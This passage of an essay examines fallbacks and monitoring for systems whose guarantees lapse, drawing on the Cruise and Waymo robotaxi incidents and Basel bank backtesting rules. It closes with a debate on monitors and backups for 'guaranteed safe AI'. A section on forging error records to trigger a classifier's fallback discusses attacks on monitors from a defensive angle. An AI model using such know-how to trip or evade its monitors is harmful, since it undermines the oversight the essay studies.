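In the rule, f was a fixed number, but here it depends on how many other cars are falling back, so a policy that is sensible for one car can be bad for the whole fleet. Drift often makes many copies of a system fall back at once, because a change in the world tends to reach all of them on the same day. An operator should therefore know how many simultaneous cases the fallback can handle, and test it at that load.

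The group of hospitals could run into the same trouble. If a nurse needs ten minutes per patient, examining all 1,000 arrivals takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Five spare nurses can examine 240 patients a day. The hospitals would do better to decide beforehand which 240 to examine, perhaps the oldest of those the classifier assigned to wait, than to leave everyone in one long queue.

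Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is reasonable, since a dark signal gives much less cause for doubt during a known power cut. But a power cut changes other things too; at some junctions, police were directing traffic by hand. The record from that Saturday is also weak evidence for dropping confirmations. Even if none of 7,000 independent crossings had led to an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate would be about one in 2,300 crossings, and some of those crossings presumably followed a confirmation.

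### A fallback that caused the injury

On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Cruise said its taxi could not avoid hitting her. The taxi then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and dragged her forward about 20 feet.

The movement was a planned safety response. Cruise explains in its recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that after a collision its cars either pull out of traffic or stay where they are, depending on the type of impact. According to Carrier Management's (2024) coverage of the technical investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, the taxi could have made an emergency stop in place. Most of the woman's body was outside the lidar's view, and the car had failed to locate her.

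Driving on as normal would have been no better, so the choice was between two fallbacks, pulling over and staying put. The same arithmetic applies. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or just in front of it. If someone is there, pulling over causes a loss H. If nobody is there, staying put causes a loss s, from blocked traffic and the risk of another crash. Staying put is better if pH > (1 − p)s. If H is 1,000 times s, the car should pull over only when it is more than 99.9% certain that nobody is there. A car that has just detected a pedestrian and lost track of her has no basis for such certainty.

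The choice between the fallbacks also depended on the perception system that had just failed to find her. Stopping in place by default would have depended on it less, though a full stop isn't safe everywhere.

Failures like this are hard to find by driving. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Cruise estimated a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles before its software update. Even at one collision every 10 million miles, a test fleet would have at least a 90% chance of driving a million miles without one. Operators rarely see a fallback in real use, so they have to stage the emergencies on a test track or in simulation.

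### Incentives to hide a lapse

Fortune (2024) writes that Cruise's early communication with some regulators after the crash mentioned that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out that it had dragged her. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired by Cruise's board to investigate, found that staff played or tried to play a video of the crash in meetings with officials. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it in the video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* also quotes the firm's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

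Whatever happened in that case, operators have a reason to hide lapses. Suppose an operator loses 10 from a suspension if it reports a lapse, and 50 if it hides the lapse and is found out. If one hidden lapse in ten is discovered, hiding loses the operator 5 on average, half as much as reporting. A regulator can raise the penalty or the chance of discovery. It can also reduce the loss from reporting honestly, which is a reason not to shut a system down automatically whenever its operator reports that it is uncertified. If every report stops the system, operators will look for ways not to report, and users won't learn that a guarantee has lapsed, which is the information they need most.

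A further remedy is to make missing evidence count against the operator. Bank regulators do this.

### The rule for trading desks

Banks must hold capital to absorb trading losses. Under the internal models approach, a bank uses its own risk model to calculate how much. The model produces a daily value at risk for each trading desk, a loss that the desk should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank then backtests the model by comparing these figures with the desk's actual results. A day when the loss exceeds the value at risk is an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

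The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, limits how many exceptions a desk can have. If a desk has more than 12 in the latest 12 months, the bank must calculate the capital for all the desk's positions with the standardised approach, a formula that regulators prescribe. The same happens if the desk has more than 30 exceptions against a lower value at risk, which its losses should exceed on 2.5% of days. A day on which the bank can't produce the profit-and-loss figure or the value at risk also counts as an exception.

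The limits are lenient. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates how often models of different quality reach a given number of exceptions in 250 independent days. The 12-exception limit gives these results:

| Share of days on which losses really exceed the value at risk | Chance of staying within 12 exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% (the model is accurate) | almost 100% |
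| 3% | 96% |
| 4% | 80% |
| 5% | 52% |

A model that is wrong five times as often as it should be therefore passes about half the time, although the second limit may catch it. This "run until an alarm" rule almost never rejects a good model, but it leaves many bad ones in use.

The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single threshold avoids both rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones. For a bank's overall model, rejecting at five exceptions would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models, while rejecting at seven would accept 37.5% of models with a true exception rate of 3%. The standards therefore use a graded response for the bank as a whole. Up to four exceptions have no consequence. From five to nine, the multiplier on the capital requirement rises in steps from 1.50 to as much as 1.92. At ten it reaches 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the model. Operators of other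 systems could copy this. The hospital might have nurses recheck a tenth of the "can wait" patients when the evidence weakens and all of them when it becomes bad.

A desk must pass a second test, which checks that the profits and losses in its risk model track those in the bank's pricing systems. The test uses a correlation and a measure of distance between distributions. The desk loses the use of its model if the correlation is below 0.70. To regain it, the desk needs a correlation above 0.80, and the distance measure and the year's exceptions must also be within their limits. A desk already using its model may continue to do so while the correlation is between those values, but it incurs a capital surcharge. The gap between the two limits prevents the switching back and forth that a single limit on the classifier's error would cause.

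The fallback is unusually good here because the desk keeps trading while the bank changes how it calculates capital, and the prescribed formula does not depend on the failed model. Regulators revised the formula partly to make it a credible fallback, according to *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Banks still have an incentive to game the rule, and the Basel Committee forbids them to assign a trader to several desks merely to improve the desks' chances of passing.

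### Why supervisors suspended the penalty in 2020

When COVID-19 hit the financial markets, exceptions rose across the industry at once. The higher multiplier for a whole bank was already in force, but the rule for single desks was not. In March 2020 the Basel Committee postponed the desk rule to January 2023, so the relief that followed applied to the multiplier.

On 30 March 2020, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase by reducing another capital requirement, the one for risks that their models leave out. In the worked example in its *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), three new exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.65 and the model-based requirement from 1,000 to 1,216.7. The bank then lowers the other requirement from 400 to 183.3, so the total stays at 1,400. On 16 April the European Central Bank took a similar measure, lowering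 a part of the multiplier that supervisors set themselves.

Both gave as a reason procyclicality, the tendency of a rule to make a downturn worse. If every bank has to find more capital in the same week, they may trade less, which makes prices swing more and produces further exceptions. The ECB (2020) also wanted banks to keep buying and selling so that investors could still trade. In June, *Regulation (EU) 2020/873 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) called the backtesting requirement "highly procyclical" in extreme volatility. It allowed supervisors to exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in the models. The PRA ended its own measure on 30 September.

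The relief is easier to defend by the size of f than by the size of q. Many models came with a guarantee that losses would exceed a certain level on only 1% of days, and in the new regime they did so more often. That guarantee had lapsed, whether or not anyone calls the models deficient. But the response could now do more harm, because raising requirements for everyone at once could deepen the crisis, much as simultaneous requests from Waymo's cars led to blocked streets.

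Operators may claim an exceptional situation whenever a fallback becomes expensive, which is often when they need the fallback. To limit this risk, supervisors granted the relief temporarily and to the whole industry, so a single bank with a bad model couldn't exempt itself. The PRA also told banks to keep recording and analysing their exceptions, so reporting continued while the consequence was suspended. The Basel standards now allow a similar exemption from the desk rule after a "major regime shift", provided banks adapt their models as quickly as practicable.

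### Fallbacks provoked on purpose

If a system falls back whenever its evidence looks bad, someone can try to force a fallback by making the evidence look bad. A competitor might want a taxi fleet to stop, and a fraudster might prefer a bank's simple backup rules to its fraud model.

The strict default is easier to attack. With 200 labelled cases, the hospital's classifier keeps its certificate at 7 errors and loses it at 8, so one forged error can be enough to stop it. A monitor that requires proof of harm would need 21 errors, so an attacker would have to add 14 forged errors to the same 7. Random sampling makes both attacks harder. Because the hospitals label only 5% of patients, an attacker has to submit about 20 false records for each one that ends up in the sample, which comes to about 20 records to stop the classifier under the strict default and 280 to trigger the monitor's alarm.

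Ignoring suspicious alarms is a poor defence, because a flood of false records changes the data and may be causing real errors. It is safer to design the fallback so that attackers gain little by triggering it. The bank's backup can do this by holding unusual payments for review instead of letting them through. The hospital can also limit the fallback to cases that look odd, so that an attacker who submits 280 strange records causes 280 extra reviews but does not affect how other patients are triaged.

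### Whether a guarantee that needs monitoring is one

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world, have raised a more basic objection. In one online exchange, a critic thought monitoring a system in use was an excellent idea but argued that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. On this view, planning for a monitor and a backup amounts to admitting that there is no guarantee.

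Every guarantee for the triage classifier has been conditional from the start, and a monitor checks for signs that those conditions have failed, so having one doesn't remove the need for the other. The objection does succeed against an unconditional guarantee, and "guaranteed safe" does sound like one. Another participant similarly noted that the word "guarantee" doesn't suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several.

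A guarantee adds more when its assumptions are easier to check than the failures it rules out. The hospital's proof about oxygen saturation is useful because staff can check the sensors' units and accuracy in an afternoon. Waiting for the system to mark a patient with dangerously low oxygen as "can wait" could take years, and the patient could die. The 7% error bound is much less useful, because the most direct way to find out whether it still holds is to measure the error again. The critic is largely right about this bound, since fresh labels provide most of the evidence and the old certificate adds little.

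Defenders of the proposal reply that a system could run on short guarantees, each lasting only until the next verification, and shut down or enter a safe mode if verification fails. Short periods alone don't help. If the world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, 100 consecutive ten-step guarantees give the same 37% probability of safety as one thousand-step guarantee.

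Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of a modelling error at each step, which gives it a guaranteed 37% probability of staying safe over a thousand steps. If a monitor catches nine in ten of these errors before they do harm, and the backup then keeps the system safe, the chance of an uncaught error falls to one in 10,000 per step and the guaranteed probability of safety rises to 90%. These figures depend on the monitor's detection rate and on a backup that works under the new conditions, and the operator needs separate evidence for both.
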